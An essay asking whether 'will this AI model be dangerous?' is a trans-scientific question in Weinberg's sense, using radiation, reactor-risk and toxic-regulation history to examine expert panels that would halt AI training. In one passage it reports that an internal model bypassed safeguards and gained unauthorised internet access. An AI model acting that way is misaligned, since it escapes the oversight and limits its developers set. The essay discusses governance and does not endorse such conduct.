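# Trans-science and whether dangerous AI capability is a question science can settle

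## Weinberg's trans-scientific questions and the decision to halt AI training

Several proposals for governing artificial intelligence would require a developer to halt the training of a model once it reaches a dangerous capability, or once experts forecast that it will. A panel of scientists would have to decide whether that point has come. In 1972, the American physicist Alvin Weinberg, then director of the Oak Ridge National Laboratory, pointed out that scientists can state some questions of fact exactly but cannot answer them through science. He called these questions trans-scientific. Most of his examples concerned radiation and nuclear reactors, where regulators also had to rule on dangers that nobody had yet observed. If "will this AI model be dangerous?" is a trans-scientific question, the halting rule would require scientists to answer a question that their science cannot settle.

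### What a halt would involve

An AI model of the kind at issue is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers set these numbers in a training run, a computation that can occupy thousands of specialised chips for months. A language model is trained on an enormous body of text and code. At each step the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training program compares the prediction with the token that follows and adjusts the parameters so that similar predictions come out slightly better. Developers call this long first stage pre-training, and shorter stages then turn the predictor into a usable product. The model's abilities develop as its predictions improve, without anyone writing them in, and the developer discovers many of them afterwards.

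During the run, the developer periodically saves copies of the parameters, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint is a working model, so people can test it before the run finishes. A structured test of this kind is called an evaluation. Evaluations may look at what a model tends to do, but a halting rule depends on capability, meaning what the model can do when someone uses it well. A model that refuses to write malicious software for ordinary users may still be able to write it, and a thief who stole the parameters could train the refusals away. A halt trigger is a stated condition under which training must stop. For example, a developer might have to stop if a checkpoint can break into a well-defended power company's network without human help, or if experts expect the finished model to be able to.

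*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty with a trigger of this type. The treaty would cover every model trained with more than a set amount of computation. AI Safety Institutes (government bodies founded by Britain, the United States and several other countries to test advanced AI) would evaluate these models during development, at intervals the institutes approve. The institutes would have to be convinced that a model poses no unacceptable risk, whether from loss of human control, another malfunction or malicious use. If they determined that it did pose such a risk, member states would have to ensure that its development paused.

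This scheme uses the amount of computation only as a first filter. More computation tends to produce more capable models, and regulators can count it. Even so, the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set the threshold anywhere between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a ten-thousandfold range. "Unacceptable risk", the condition that actually stops the training, has no unit of measurement. Finke (2026) met the same difficulty in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* when he asked on what conditions states should relax a limit on AI development. He observed that a condition everyone can check without argument generally tracks the real danger less closely than one that calls for judgement. States choosing a trigger for halting training would face the same trade-off.

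A trigger based on a forecast requires evidence to forecast from, and on November 22, 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed one candidate. He suggested that AI developers commit to common limits that they would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor the behaviour of models reaches a concrete milestone. He would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model remains about the next token. A perplexity of two means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it had to pick between two equally likely tokens. Researchers usually quote the logarithm. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the values Pachocki disclosed: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for the models in which OpenAI says it saw transformative abilities in cybersecurity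 and mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is customary, perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to about 2.5 for GPT-4. A small change in the score has therefore accompanied a large change in what the models can do. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.7 and 0.68, but he wrote that he does not know what they will be, and that it was not obvious in advance that the earlier ones would appear where they did.

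That admission matters for the halting rule because a developer may be able to forecast the score but not the ability that comes with it. Pachocki also acknowledged, in remarks reproduced in Mint's *Explained*, that perplexity corresponds to no task anyone cares about, and that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, raises capability drastically without lowering perplexity. On LessWrong, Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, added that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, divides each word into many more tokens than OpenAI does, so a naive per-token comparison would place Anthropic's models closer to any fixed limit. Pachocki named no first limit or starting date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. International Business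 Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays a Reuters report that he also left open who would verify the milestone.

Companies have already stopped or postponed training voluntarily. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September 2026, after an internal model bypassed safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. On November 30 Anthropic said it would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, as a precaution rather than in response to a particular incident. The delay was meant to allow time for work on security and alignment. A panel under a halting rule would have a harder task than either company, because it would have to justify a stop to an unwilling developer based on something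 that might happen later.

### Weinberg's definition and the problem of the mice

Weinberg (1972), in *Science and trans-science*, was mainly concerned with public decisions that depend on questions scientists cannot answer. He called these questions trans-scientific and defined them as questions of fact that scientists can state in the language of science but that "are unanswerable by science; they transcend science". When a decision depends on such a question, scientists cannot do their half of the division of labour that people commonly imagine, in which scientists say whether a trip to the moon is feasible and politicians say whether the country should go. Weinberg thought this picture too simple even where the science is clear, because ends and means are hard to separate.

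Weinberg's leading example is the genetic effect of low doses of radiation. Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the spontaneous mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, then 150 millirems, about a two-hundredth as much, should raise the rate by half of one per cent. Doses of this size mattered for policy because the bodies that set radiation standards had accepted a yearly dose of about 170 millirems for a suitably chosen part of the population. Testing the predicted effect directly would take about 8 billion mice at the 95 per cent confidence level, and 195 million even at 60 per cent.

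The number is so large because the effect is small and chance is noisy. Suppose that a share *p* of untreated mice carry a new mutation, and that radiation raises this share by a fraction *d*. An experimenter divides *N* mice into two equal groups, irradiates one of them and compares the results. The difference to look for is *p* × *d*. But two groups of mice will differ somewhat even if nobody irradiates either, and when mutations are rare the typical size of that accidental difference is about 2√(*p*/*N*). The real effect has to exceed the accidental one by some factor *z*, which grows with the confidence the experimenter wants. Solving for the number of mice gives

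*N* ≈ 4*z*² / (*p* × *d*²).

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many mice, and detecting one a tenth as large takes a hundred times as many, because the difference due to chance shrinks only with the square root of the number of mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, the number of mice needed therefore grows with the inverse square of the dose.

Weinberg did not print this formula, but his numbers agree with it. For a test that looks only for an increase, *z* is 1.645 at 95 per cent confidence and 0.253 at 60 per cent. The squares of these values differ by a factor of 42, and Weinberg's 8 billion mice are 41 times his 195 million. In a footnote, he raised the dose thirtyfold, to about 5 rem, to represent what a woman might receive over her child-bearing years. Dividing 8 billion by thirty squared, or 900, gives about 9 million mice, close to his figure of about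 10 million. He did not state the spontaneous mutation rate he assumed, but the formula gives his 8 billion if roughly one mouse in 20,000 carries the mutation without the added radiation.

The same rule holds for studies of people. *Cancer risks attributable to low doses of ionizing radiation* (Brenner, Doll and colleagues, 2003) gives the example of a study that needs 500 people to measure the effect of 1,000 millisieverts, 50,000 people at 100 millisieverts, and about 5 million at 10. Weinberg's 150 millirems is 1.5 millisieverts, which by this rule would require more than 200 million people. Three decades after his paper, Brenner and colleagues put the lowest single dose with good evidence of extra cancers at about 10 to 50 millisieverts, well above the dose he had chosen. They noted that several quite different curves fit the data from higher doses equally well but diverge at doses too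 low to study. As the dose decreases, the risk might fall in a straight line, fall more slowly, or vanish at some threshold. Researchers have to choose among these possibilities by reasoning about how radiation damages cells.

Failure to detect a risk does not show that the risk is absent. Weinberg argued more generally that no finite experiment can prove that something in the environment is totally harmless, because a null result always leaves some probability of an effect too small for that experiment to find. He thought that people discussing environmental hazards in public had largely forgotten this.

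### Reactors, dams, individuals and priorities

Weinberg's next example is the chance of an extremely unlikely event, such as a catastrophic accident at a nuclear reactor. Engineers estimate it by drawing a tree of possible accidents in which each branch begins with the failure of a component. Many of the components have long test records, so the engineers know how often each one fails and can combine the rates. The result might be 10⁻⁷ per reactor per year, or one accident in ten million years of operation. Weinberg found such results suspect because the probability is too small to check and no one can prove that the tree includes every way the reactor could fail.

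Weinberg wrote that checking the estimate directly would mean building about 1,000 reactors and running them for 10,000 years. Over those ten million reactor-years, a rate of 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year predicts one accident. Even this impractical experiment would leave much uncertain, because if the estimate were exactly right, there would still be a 37 per cent chance of seeing no accident.

Weinberg classed some questions about reactor safety as scientific and others as trans-scientific. If every safety rod in a boiling water reactor failed when the turbine tripped, a catastrophe would follow unless the designers had provided some further countermeasure. He considered this a strictly scientific matter on which the facts were beyond dispute. Whether all the rods could ever fail together was trans-scientific. Everyone who had studied it agreed that the probability was extremely small, but some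 experts called the event incredible and others did not. Disagreement alone did not make a question trans-scientific for Weinberg. Experts also disagreed at the time about whether emergency cooling systems would work, after small-scale experiments at Idaho Falls had raised doubts, but he classed that dispute as scientific because more experiments and analysis could resolve it.

The distinction applies readily to AI. Grid engineers can study whether the lights would go out if a model could break into a power grid's control systems unaided and someone directed it to. Whether the model now in training will be able to do that is closer to the question about the rods.

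Weinberg found a wider class of trans-scientific questions in engineering. Engineers work to a schedule and a budget, so they cannot examine every question with full scientific rigour. An engineer who is unsure how much a new alloy will creep (slowly deform under load) makes the part thicker than it probably needs to be, by an amount that depends on the budget. For a small device such as a jet engine, the manufacturer builds a full-scale prototype to find the faults. Nobody does this for a structure the size of the Aswan Dam, and since such a structure may stay in service for a century, it would make little sense to wait for a prototype's weaknesses to appear before starting on the next one. Weinberg concluded that engineers can never completely remove uncertainty from an advancing technology, because they are always extrapolating to conditions that no one has tried.

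Developers can train small AI models before a large one, much as a bridge designer can test a scale model, but as with the dam, the only way to make a full-scale prototype is to build the real thing. Engineers usually reduce their uncertainty by building a prototype, which is the step in dispute under a rule that forbids building a dangerous model. Developers do have an advantage over dam builders, because they can test a checkpoint halfway through training.

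Weinberg thought a particular person's behaviour was harder for science to predict than any machine's. Physicists can predict the path of a specific object from its position, its velocity and the forces on it. They can also predict very exactly how a collection of atoms will behave, since every hydrogen atom is the same as every other. People vary widely and are conscious, so social scientists can at best predict the average behaviour of large groups. Yet public decisions often depend on what one individual will do. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, President Kennedy had to estimate what Khrushchev would do. Weinberg offered it only as an impression, but he thought this limit was basic and would remain even as social science matured.

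The last questions concern priorities within science, namely whether to favour pure or applied research, and whether to favour the search for new facts over the ordering of old ones. Weinberg held that the answers depend on "scientific values" or taste, and that research cannot settle matters of taste, even though these questions look like internal matters for scientists.

### Three ways of transcending science

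Weinberg distinguished three senses in which his examples go beyond science. Answering the question about low-dose radiation would be impossibly expensive. The subject matter of the social sciences varies too much for the strict methods of the natural sciences to apply. The choice of priorities is a moral or aesthetic judgement about what is valuable, not what is true.

The differences matter for AI because each kind of obstacle needs a different remedy, and some may have none. More money, a cheaper method or a better theory can overcome cost. Weinberg acknowledged that science could conceivably answer both the mouse and the reactor questions, given enough time and money. Larger samples may reduce the problem of variability a little, but they will never include the one person whose choice matters. Evidence alone cannot settle a question of value, because two people can agree on every fact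 and still answer it differently.

Weinberg's third sense of "trans-scientific" also falls outside his own definition. He defined trans-scientific questions as questions of fact, but the third sense concerns the choice of priorities, which he says is not a question of fact. It seems best to keep the definition and treat value questions as a separate but related kind. They arise in the same decisions, and people easily mistake them for factual questions, which is a real risk with a word like "unacceptable".

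Weinberg used the supersonic transport, a passenger jet whose development the United States was debating around 1970, to show how a single decision can involve scientific, trans-scientific and political questions. He regarded the link between extra sunlight and skin cancer as settled science. There was less direct evidence for the effect of the engines' nitric oxide on the ozone layer, and he considered that question partly scientific and partly trans-scientific. Whether to build the aircraft depended mainly on what else the country might want to do with the money, and he left that question to politics. He advised answering every part of a decision that science can answer before turning to the rest.

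### Four questions inside "is this model dangerous?"

The panel's question can be divided in a similar way. A ruling that training must stop because a model is dangerous answers four separate questions, and someone could be right about one and wrong about another.

*What will the finished model be able to do?* A trigger that acts on forecasts depends on the answer. The panel has to extrapolate from smaller models, earlier checkpoints and fitted curves to a model that does not exist yet. It is in the same position as Weinberg's engineer without a full-scale prototype, and it also has the problem Pachocki described of not knowing which abilities to look for.

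Tests can provide evidence about what the present model can do. If a checkpoint breaks into a realistic copy of a power company's network, the panel knows it has that ability. A failed attempt doesn't rule the ability out, because the testers may have missed a method that would have worked. The panel is then more like an experimenter whose irradiated mice look normal. Scholefield and colleagues accept that evaluations cannot give total confidence in a model's safety, and they report that nobody in the field claims otherwise.

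*What harm would follow?* For a capability to cause harm, either someone who wants to misuse the model has to obtain it or the model has to act harmfully without instructions, and in both cases the defences have to fail. An estimate of the harm might use an accident tree, with a probability at each branch, but Weinberg's worry that the tree leaves a branch out would apply here too. Several branches would also depend on what particular people decide to do. Engineers can take a reactor component's failure rate from its test record, but there is no such record for an attacker who has not yet decided whether to act.

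*Is that much harm too much?* This is the question of value. Suppose the panel knew that finishing the model carried a one in a thousand chance of a disaster of a given size. It would still have to set that chance against the medicines or economic growth the model might bring, and against what rival developers would do in the meantime. Knowing more about neural networks would not by itself determine how to weigh these.

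Proposals for expert rulings tend to treat the four questions as one. In the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues drafted, institutes answer all four at once when they determine that a model poses "unacceptable risk". Finke considered a council of experts who would estimate the likelihood that unrestricted AI development would cause catastrophic harm, such as human extinction, over a period such as 25 years. That single prediction would cover everything from the state of the technology to the fate of humanity. He foresaw that states might reject the council's view because they weighed the risks differently, caring more about mass unemployment, for example, and less about AI systems that escape control. They might also be more or less cautious than the council. In either case, they could still agree with the council about the facts. Finke also expected governments to resent such rulings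 as a limit on their sovereignty.

He also considered giving the council narrower work. States would name specific technical problems they consider central to safe development, and the council would judge whether anyone had solved them. Mathematicians do something similar with the Millennium Prize Problems, a published list of unsolved problems with a reward for each. Experts are better placed to judge a proof than to estimate the odds of extinction. But states would still face the broad question when drawing up the list, because someone must decide whether solving those problems would make further development safe enough.

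### The argument against expert authority

A developer who did not want to stop could turn Weinberg's idea into an objection to the whole arrangement. It runs as follows.

1. Experts have authority to rule on a question only because they know the answer, and only as far as they know it.
2. Nobody can know whether a model still in training will be dangerous.
3. Therefore experts have no authority to rule that it will be, or to halt its training on that ground.

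Weinberg did not draw this conclusion. He thought that scientists facing a trans-scientific question still have a duty to say where science ends, and that the public has a right to join the debate. The argument has force, though. Its first premise is the usual reason for deferring to a doctor or a structural engineer, and its second seems to follow from what developers say about the next generation of models.

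The conclusion follows only if "know" means the same thing in both premises. If it means certainty, the second premise is easy to grant, but the first is too strict, since the engineer with the new alloy is not certain how it will creep and people still cross her bridges. If "know" means only judging markedly better than other people can, the first premise looks reasonable, but the second becomes the much bolder claim that nobody can judge an unfinished model's danger better than a layperson could. Showing this would require comparing experts' judgements with what happened, and the claim could easily be true of some of the four questions and false of others. For example, a tester might know very well what a checkpoint can do but be no better than anyone else at guessing what a terrorist will do with it.

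"Cannot" also needs care, because it can refer to different kinds of obstacles. Counting 8 billion mice was impossible in 1972 because of the expense, but predicting a stranger's future decisions is impossible for reasons that have little to do with expense. The second premise is much weaker if a few years of research could provide the missing knowledge.

Even if the argument succeeds, it is not a reason to continue training. If nobody can know that the unfinished model will be dangerous, nobody can know that it will be safe either. A developer who continues because its own experts say the model will be safe is relying on the same authority that, according to the argument, the panel lacks.

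## Questions science can never answer and questions it has not yet answered

Scientists may be unable to answer a question because nobody has found a way yet, or because there is no way. The physicist Harvey Brooks drew this distinction in a letter to *Minerva*, the journal that had published Weinberg's paper. He found the idea of trans-science useful for discussing political controversies, but he thought Weinberg's examples mixed questions that the institutions of science could never answer with questions they could not yet answer with the knowledge of the time.

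Whether a question is unanswerable or only unanswered affects what a regulator should do next. If a few years of research could supply the missing knowledge, it may make sense to fund it and delay the decision. If no research could, the regulator gains nothing by waiting and may as well decide now on other grounds.

Brooks had a point, because Weinberg used two standards. He first defined trans-scientific questions as those that science cannot answer, without qualification. Later in the same paper, he discussed when a formal hearing, with opposing witnesses and cross-examination, should replace ordinary scientific debate. There he counted a question as trans-scientific if neither existing knowledge nor reasonably quick research at a proportionate cost could answer it. By this looser standard, a question's status depends on the deadline and the budget. The dispute over emergency cooling systems,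 which he had classed as scientific, would have been trans-scientific for a licensing board that had to rule within a month.

Weinberg's mouse experiment also shows that a question can be easier to answer than the obvious experiment suggests. In a footnote, he mentioned indirect evidence that the effect of X-rays at low doses is proportional to the square of the dose rather than to the dose itself. If so, a dose of 150 millirems would raise the mutation rate by one part in 40,000 instead of one part in 200, and detecting the increase directly would take about 320 trillion mice instead of 8 billion. But anyone who could establish that relationship would no longer need the experiment. Weinberg called the evidence suggestive but not definitive, since it too extrapolated from higher doses. Still, a better understanding of how radiation damages cells might one day answer the question, even though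 the mouse experiment will never be feasible.

### Weinberg's second definition

Weinberg returned to the subject in *Science and Its Limits* (1986), an essay in a National Academy of Engineering volume on hazards. He began with what he called the regulator's dilemma. Scientists could trace Los Angeles smog to liquid hydrocarbons, so the regulator knew which emissions to control. When people began to ask how much cancer is caused by a tenth of the natural background radiation, scientists had no answer, but the law still required the regulator to regulate.

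*Science and Its Limits* draws the line between science and trans-science differently, by how well an event's probability is known. Science covers events that are fully determined and events whose probability scientists can state precisely, while trans-science covers events whose probability is itself highly uncertain. Nobody can say which drivers will die on the roads next year, but statisticians can forecast the number of deaths very well, so road deaths belong to science. In 1985 nobody could forecast the number of serious reactor accidents nearly as reliably.

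Weinberg also distinguished two kinds of rare event. In an accident, the causes are clear and only the likelihood is uncertain. If a car hits a pedestrian, nobody doubts that the car caused the injury. With a low-level exposure, the causal link is also uncertain. If someone blames an illness on lead from the car's exhaust, the dispute is over whether the lead caused it.

The new definition is more practical than the old one because a regulator can check how well the probability of an event is known today without first deciding whether science could ever do better. The new definition also leaves out questions of value, which have no probability. But "highly uncertain" is a matter of degree, and Weinberg named no threshold. He called the boundary fuzzy and thought it might recede towards rarer events as science progressed. He no longer claimed to know which questions of fact were permanently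 unanswerable. Asked when an event is so rare that predicting it lies outside science forever, he answered that "clearly we cannot say".

### Reactor accidents and the value of a clean record

The accident trees that Weinberg distrusted in 1972 are part of a method called probabilistic risk assessment. The method became widely known through the *Reactor Safety Study*, which Norman Rasmussen led for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975. The trees include both equipment failures and human errors, such as a pump failing to start and an operator then misreading a signal. Engineers also estimate the damage each sequence of failures would cause. The result is a curve showing the probability of each size of disaster per year of reactor operation.

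Suppose a reactor loses its normal cooling once every ten years, and its main emergency pump and backup pump each fail to start one time in 100. If the two pumps fail independently, the reactor loses all cooling at a rate of 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 per year, or once in 100,000 years. Now suppose both pumps draw power from the same cable, and a fault in the cable disables them together one time in 1,000. The rate rises to about once in 9,000 years. Even with perfect test records for each pump, an estimate that left the cable fault out of its list of accident sequences would be wrong by a factor of eleven.

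Rasmussen's median estimate for a core melt, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and melts, was 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. The core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted in 1979, after the industry had run light-water reactors (the most common type) for only about 700 reactor-years. At Rasmussen's median rate, the chance of a melt that early was about 3 per cent. However, Rasmussen thought his estimate might be off by a factor of ten in either direction, and at the upper limit of 1 in 2,000 the chance was about 30 per cent. The Three Mile Island reactor also differed from those he had assessed, and Weinberg thought this could account for most of the discrepancy. That may be a fair defence of the calculation, but it is less comforting for the public, because people also live near reactors that no one has analysed.

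After the accident, the world's light-water reactors ran for some 1,500 reactor-years without another core melt. Weinberg used this record to estimate an upper limit on the rate of core melts. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year, the chance of getting through one reactor-year safely would be 0.999, and the chance of getting through 1,500 would be 0.999 to the power of 1,500, which is very nearly *e*^(−1.5), or 22 per cent. Weinberg therefore said with 78 per cent confidence that the rate was lower than 1 in 1,000. This means that if the rate were 1 in 1,000 or worse, a record this clean would occur at most 22 per cent of the time. It does not mean that there is a 78 per cent probability that the rate is lower.

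The same reasoning gives a general rule. Suppose something has gone right in all of *n* trials, and *p* is the chance of failure in each. The chance of such a record is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to *e*^(−*np*) when *p* is small. An investigator who wants 95 per cent confidence rejects any *p* that would make the record less than 5 per cent likely. Since *e*^(−3) is almost exactly 0.05, the largest *p* that survives is

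*p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

Weinberg used this arithmetic without stating the rule. He expected about 500 light-water reactors to run until 2000, which would bring the record to roughly 9,000 reactor-years. If the record stayed clean, he wrote, one could say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate was no higher than 1 in 3,000, which is 3 divided by 9,000. The rule also fits an example in *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation* (Wagner 1995), which quotes a calculation that showing a chemical gives cancer to fewer than one animal in a million would take three million exposed animals, plus three million others for comparison.

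Under this rule, halving the rate to be excluded doubles the number of trials needed, whereas in Weinberg's mouse example, halving the effect of radiation quadrupled the number of mice. Some mice carry mutations without any added radiation, but reactor cores have no such background rate of melting, so a single melt is informative.

Weinberg concluded that time "annihilates uncertainty" about how often accidents happen. The table applies his method to Rasmussen's estimates.

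| True rate of core melts per reactor-year | Chance of 1,500 clean reactor-years | Chance of 9,000 clean reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 22% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 2,000 (Rasmussen's upper limit) | 47% | 1% |
| 1 in 3,000 | 61% | 5% |
| 1 in 20,000 (Rasmussen's median) | 93% | 64% |
| 1 in 200,000 (Rasmussen's lower limit) | 99% | 96% |

A clean record of 9,000 reactor-years would nearly rule out the high rates. It would do little to distinguish Rasmussen's median from his lower limit, since the record would be fairly likely under either. Excluding a rate of 1 in 20,000 with 95 per cent confidence would take 60,000 clean reactor-years, or 120 years with 500 reactors. No clean record, however long, can show that the rate is zero. Weinberg repeated with approval a related point that Brooks often made, that nobody can prove an event is impossible unless a law of nature forbids it. Weinberg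 thought American legislators had overlooked this when they banned any food additive that causes cancer at any dose. No law of nature prevents a single molecule of a pollutant from causing a cancer, but he did not consider that a reason to worry about one molecule.

The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the trials are alike and that one failure does not cause another. Light-water reactors did reach 2000 without another core melt, but in March 2011 one tsunami led to melts in three reactors at Fukushima in Japan. Because the three melts had a common cause, they can't be treated as independent trials.

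For AI, the harder requirement to meet is that the trials be alike. If a model fails at the same task 300 times, the rule still allows for a success rate of one in 100. That record does not automatically apply to the model's successor, which developers train to do things its predecessor could not. Like Rasmussen in 1975, a panel ruling on an unfinished model has an analysis but no operating record for the design in question.

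Operating experience helps even less with the size of the harm. The worst accident in Rasmussen's study, with a probability of one in a billion per reactor-year, would cause an estimated 3,300 early deaths, 45,000 early illnesses, and 1,500 cancers a year among 10 million people. Nearly all the cancers would come from doses too low for anyone to measure the effect. Weinberg thought the study would have been more defensible without the cancer figure. He suggested counting illnesses only among people who received high doses and reporting only the total dose for everyone else.

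### Comparing two designs

Weinberg considered risk assessment much more reliable for comparing two similar designs than for estimating the absolute risk of either. He imagined two reactors that are identical except that reactor A has two auxiliary water supply systems and reactor B has only one. To say how much safer A is, an engineer mainly needs to know how often the extra system would fail. Any other uncertainties are the same for both reactors, so they largely cancel out when she divides one risk by the other.

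The cancellation is incomplete because a danger missing from the analysis adds to the risk of both reactors. Suppose the engineers calculate a melt rate of 1 in 10,000 per year for B and 1 in 100,000 for A, making A look ten times safer. If both reactors also share an overlooked weakness that causes a melt once in 10,000 years, the true rates are about 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 9,000. A is still safer, but by a factor of less than two, so the mistake changes the ratio but not the ranking. This fits Weinberg's more modest claim that a reactor is safer once engineers have corrected the defects the analysis found, whether or not anyone can say how much safer.

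Comparing risks can also help when the absolute figures are poor. Engineers had hundreds of thousands of dam-years of experience, and about 1 in 10,000 dams fails each year. Weinberg thought reactors could be roughly compared with dams even if the estimate of reactor risk was uncertain by a factor of ten.

A panel could use the same approach by asking whether a checkpoint is more dangerous than a model already in public use, rather than how dangerous it is. If the two models differ little, testers can concentrate on the difference. The method gets weaker as the gap grows, and a halting rule matters most when the gap is large.

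### Disputes over the line itself

Weinberg assumed that people would try to sort questions honestly. Jasanoff (1987), in *Contested Boundaries in Policy-Relevant Science*, studied how people sorted them in American disputes over chemicals that may cause cancer. When an agency proposes a rule, the parties expose every weakness in the supporting studies. The agency then has to assemble a scientific rationale plausible enough to legitimize its decision. According to Jasanoff, scientists, officials and interest groups dispute terms such as "trans-science" and draw the line between science and policy where it suits them, because whoever draws it also settles who may interpret the evidence.

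In a speech published by the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, the speaker called risk assessment a "trans-science" activity. He observed that the Environmental Protection Agency was concerned with cancer risks thousands of times smaller than studies of human populations can detect, so its risk assessments were hypotheses that nobody could test. Weinberg would have agreed with the description, but a critic of the agency can use it to suggest that the agency's limits lack a scientific basis, while a supporter can use it to argue that the agency has to set limits without waiting for proof.

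The distinction can still hold despite Jasanoff's finding, because people can apply a label correctly even when it serves their own ends. An experiment requiring 8 billion mice, for example, would have been unaffordable regardless of lobbying. But her finding does give a reason to ask who is classifying the question. Treating the danger as beyond science helps a developer who wants to keep training if everyone then concludes that the panel has no standing. A panel that wants more power benefits when everyone treats "unacceptable risk" as a scientific finding, because no legislature then needs to be consulted.

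Wagner, a legal scholar, argued that American regulatory agencies exaggerate the role of science in setting limits for toxic chemicals to avoid answering for their policy choices, a practice she called the science charade. Her definition of trans-science is closer to Brooks's category of temporarily unanswerable questions. It covers questions that scientists agree experiments cannot currently answer, so that any answer rests mainly on untested inferences, as well as major scientific disputes that no one can resolve soon.

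Her example is the question of how much formaldehyde in drinking water would give one person in a million cancer. It sounds like a single scientific question, but an agency answers it in steps:

1. Someone decides whether to count every tumour in the test animals or only the malignant ones. Science gives limited guidance.
2. Researchers measure how many tumours high doses cause in the animals. This is ordinary science.
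3. Someone chooses a curve to extend the results down to low doses. Biological theory suggests several plausible curves, but experiments cannot pick one.
4. Someone decides how to get from animals to people. Agencies often assume that people are a hundred times more sensitive, which is a choice to be cautious.

Later steps in setting an exposure limit involve more measurement, but the limit is published as one number, and a reader cannot tell which parts of it came from the laboratory. The choice of dose-response curve can affect that number more than all the measurements do. For the artificial sweetener saccharin, Wagner reported that different curves put the risk from the same exposure anywhere from one death per billion people to 1,200 cancers per million, a range of more than a millionfold.

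*The Reverse Science Charade* (Conrad, 2003) calls Wagner's thesis "fundamentally correct in many cases". Conrad was counsel for the American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical manufacturers, though he wrote in his own name. Manufacturers and environmental advocates usually want different limits, so his agreement lends the thesis some support.

Scientists can avoid pretense by saying where their knowledge stops. In 1972 a committee of the National Research Council estimated that exposing every American to 170 millirems of radiation a year for 30 years would cause between 3,000 and 15,000 cancer deaths annually. In 1980 its successor wrote that it "does not know" whether a comparable dose, about 100 millirads a year, harms people. *Science and Its Limits* praises the later statement. Weinberg accepted the earlier committee's upper figure but thought it should have said the lower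 one might be zero.

### Post-normal science

The philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz thought Weinberg had not gone far enough. In *Post-Normal Science and the complexity of transitions towards sustainability*, Ravetz (2006) recalled that their work began as a criticism of probabilistic risk assessment. He said nuclear analysts had reasoned that a one-in-a-million risk is acceptable, and therefore that science had proved any plant with such a risk safe. This reasoning presents a value judgement about acceptable risk as a scientific proof. Ravetz saw Weinberg's distinction as one of degree, since Weinberg was pleased whenever better techniques turned a trans-scientific question into a scientific one. Ravetz and Funtowicz wanted to show that some problems differ in kind from the puzzles scientists normally solve.

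*Science for the Post-Normal Age* (Funtowicz and Ravetz, 1993) places problems on a diagram with uncertainty on one axis and the stakes of the decision on the other. Applied science is near the corner where both are low, and researchers can handle it with routine methods. Professional judgement, such as a surgeon's or a senior engineer's, is further out. Post-normal science covers problems where either uncertainty or the stakes are very high. Typically, "facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high and decisions urgent". Funtowicz and Ravetz want an "extended peer community" to check the evidence in such cases, including both specialists and the people who will live with the result.

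Ravetz's favourite example comes from Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a group of citizens examined the safety of a proposed Harvard laboratory for experiments on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms). The building had ants, and nobody could get rid of them without closing and cleaning all the laboratories. People didn't need to be insect experts to see that ants could carry material out. Outsiders can be good at spotting a sequence of events that a risk assessment should include.

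The ant example is a strong reason to widen the circle of reviewers, but weaker evidence of a difference in kind. Whether ants can get out of a laboratory is an ordinary question of fact. Higher stakes change how much evidence people should demand and who should have to provide it, but they do not make a fact harder to establish. Funtowicz and Ravetz classify whole decisions, and a decision with disputed values does differ in kind from a puzzle. But the factual questions within it may still differ only in how hard they are to answer, as Weinberg thought.

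Amodio, in *A Post-Normal Science Framework for Rethinking EU AI Governance* (2025), applies their idea to the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. She finds a contradiction between the Act's recognition that AI systems change and behave unpredictably and its use of fixed risk categories, technical standards and checks that products meet those standards. These methods only make sense if regulators can know the risks in advance. She adds that industry plays a large part in writing the standards, so companies' priorities may be presented as neutral technical requirements. This resembles the charade Wagner describes, except that it takes place in standards bodies rather than agencies.

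Amodio also contrasts AI policy with European environmental law, which treats uncertainty as a possible reason to act before the evidence is complete. She argues that AI policy usually treats uncertainty as a temporary gap that more data will fill, when it is part of the technology. Her criticism of this method holds even if she is wrong about the technology, but her claim about the technology needs more support than she gives it. Testing can remove some uncertainty about AI. For example, a developer who does not know whether a model can write a certain kind of program can often find out in an afternoon. Brooks's distinction therefore has to be applied to each question separately, not to AI as a whole.

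Weinberg also replied to a more radical criticism from British sociologists, made in the years before he wrote the 1986 essay. As he described them, they held that social conditions determine scientific views, even on well-established matters. He conceded in *Science and Its Limits* that values always mix with facts near the boundary with trans-science. A scientist who thinks nuclear power is evil will probably read the data on leukaemia at Nagasaki differently from one who has spent a career making reactors work. But values have less influence on questions further from the boundary. Soviet and American scientists disagreed about missile defence, yet they agreed on how readily uranium-235 absorbs neutrons and on how long a pi-meson, a short-lived particle, survives. Weinberg asked how anyone could tell an expert from a charlatan if even such results were only negotiated among rivals.

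Weinberg's reply counts against the radical view. It doesn't refute Jasanoff and Wagner, because the disputes they studied took place at the boundary, where he had already granted that values matter. His reply also suggests a rough check for a panel. When people who would gain from opposite answers agree on a fact, as the Soviets and Americans did, the fact is probably on the scientific side of that boundary. Disagreement is less informative, as Weinberg had noted in 1972.

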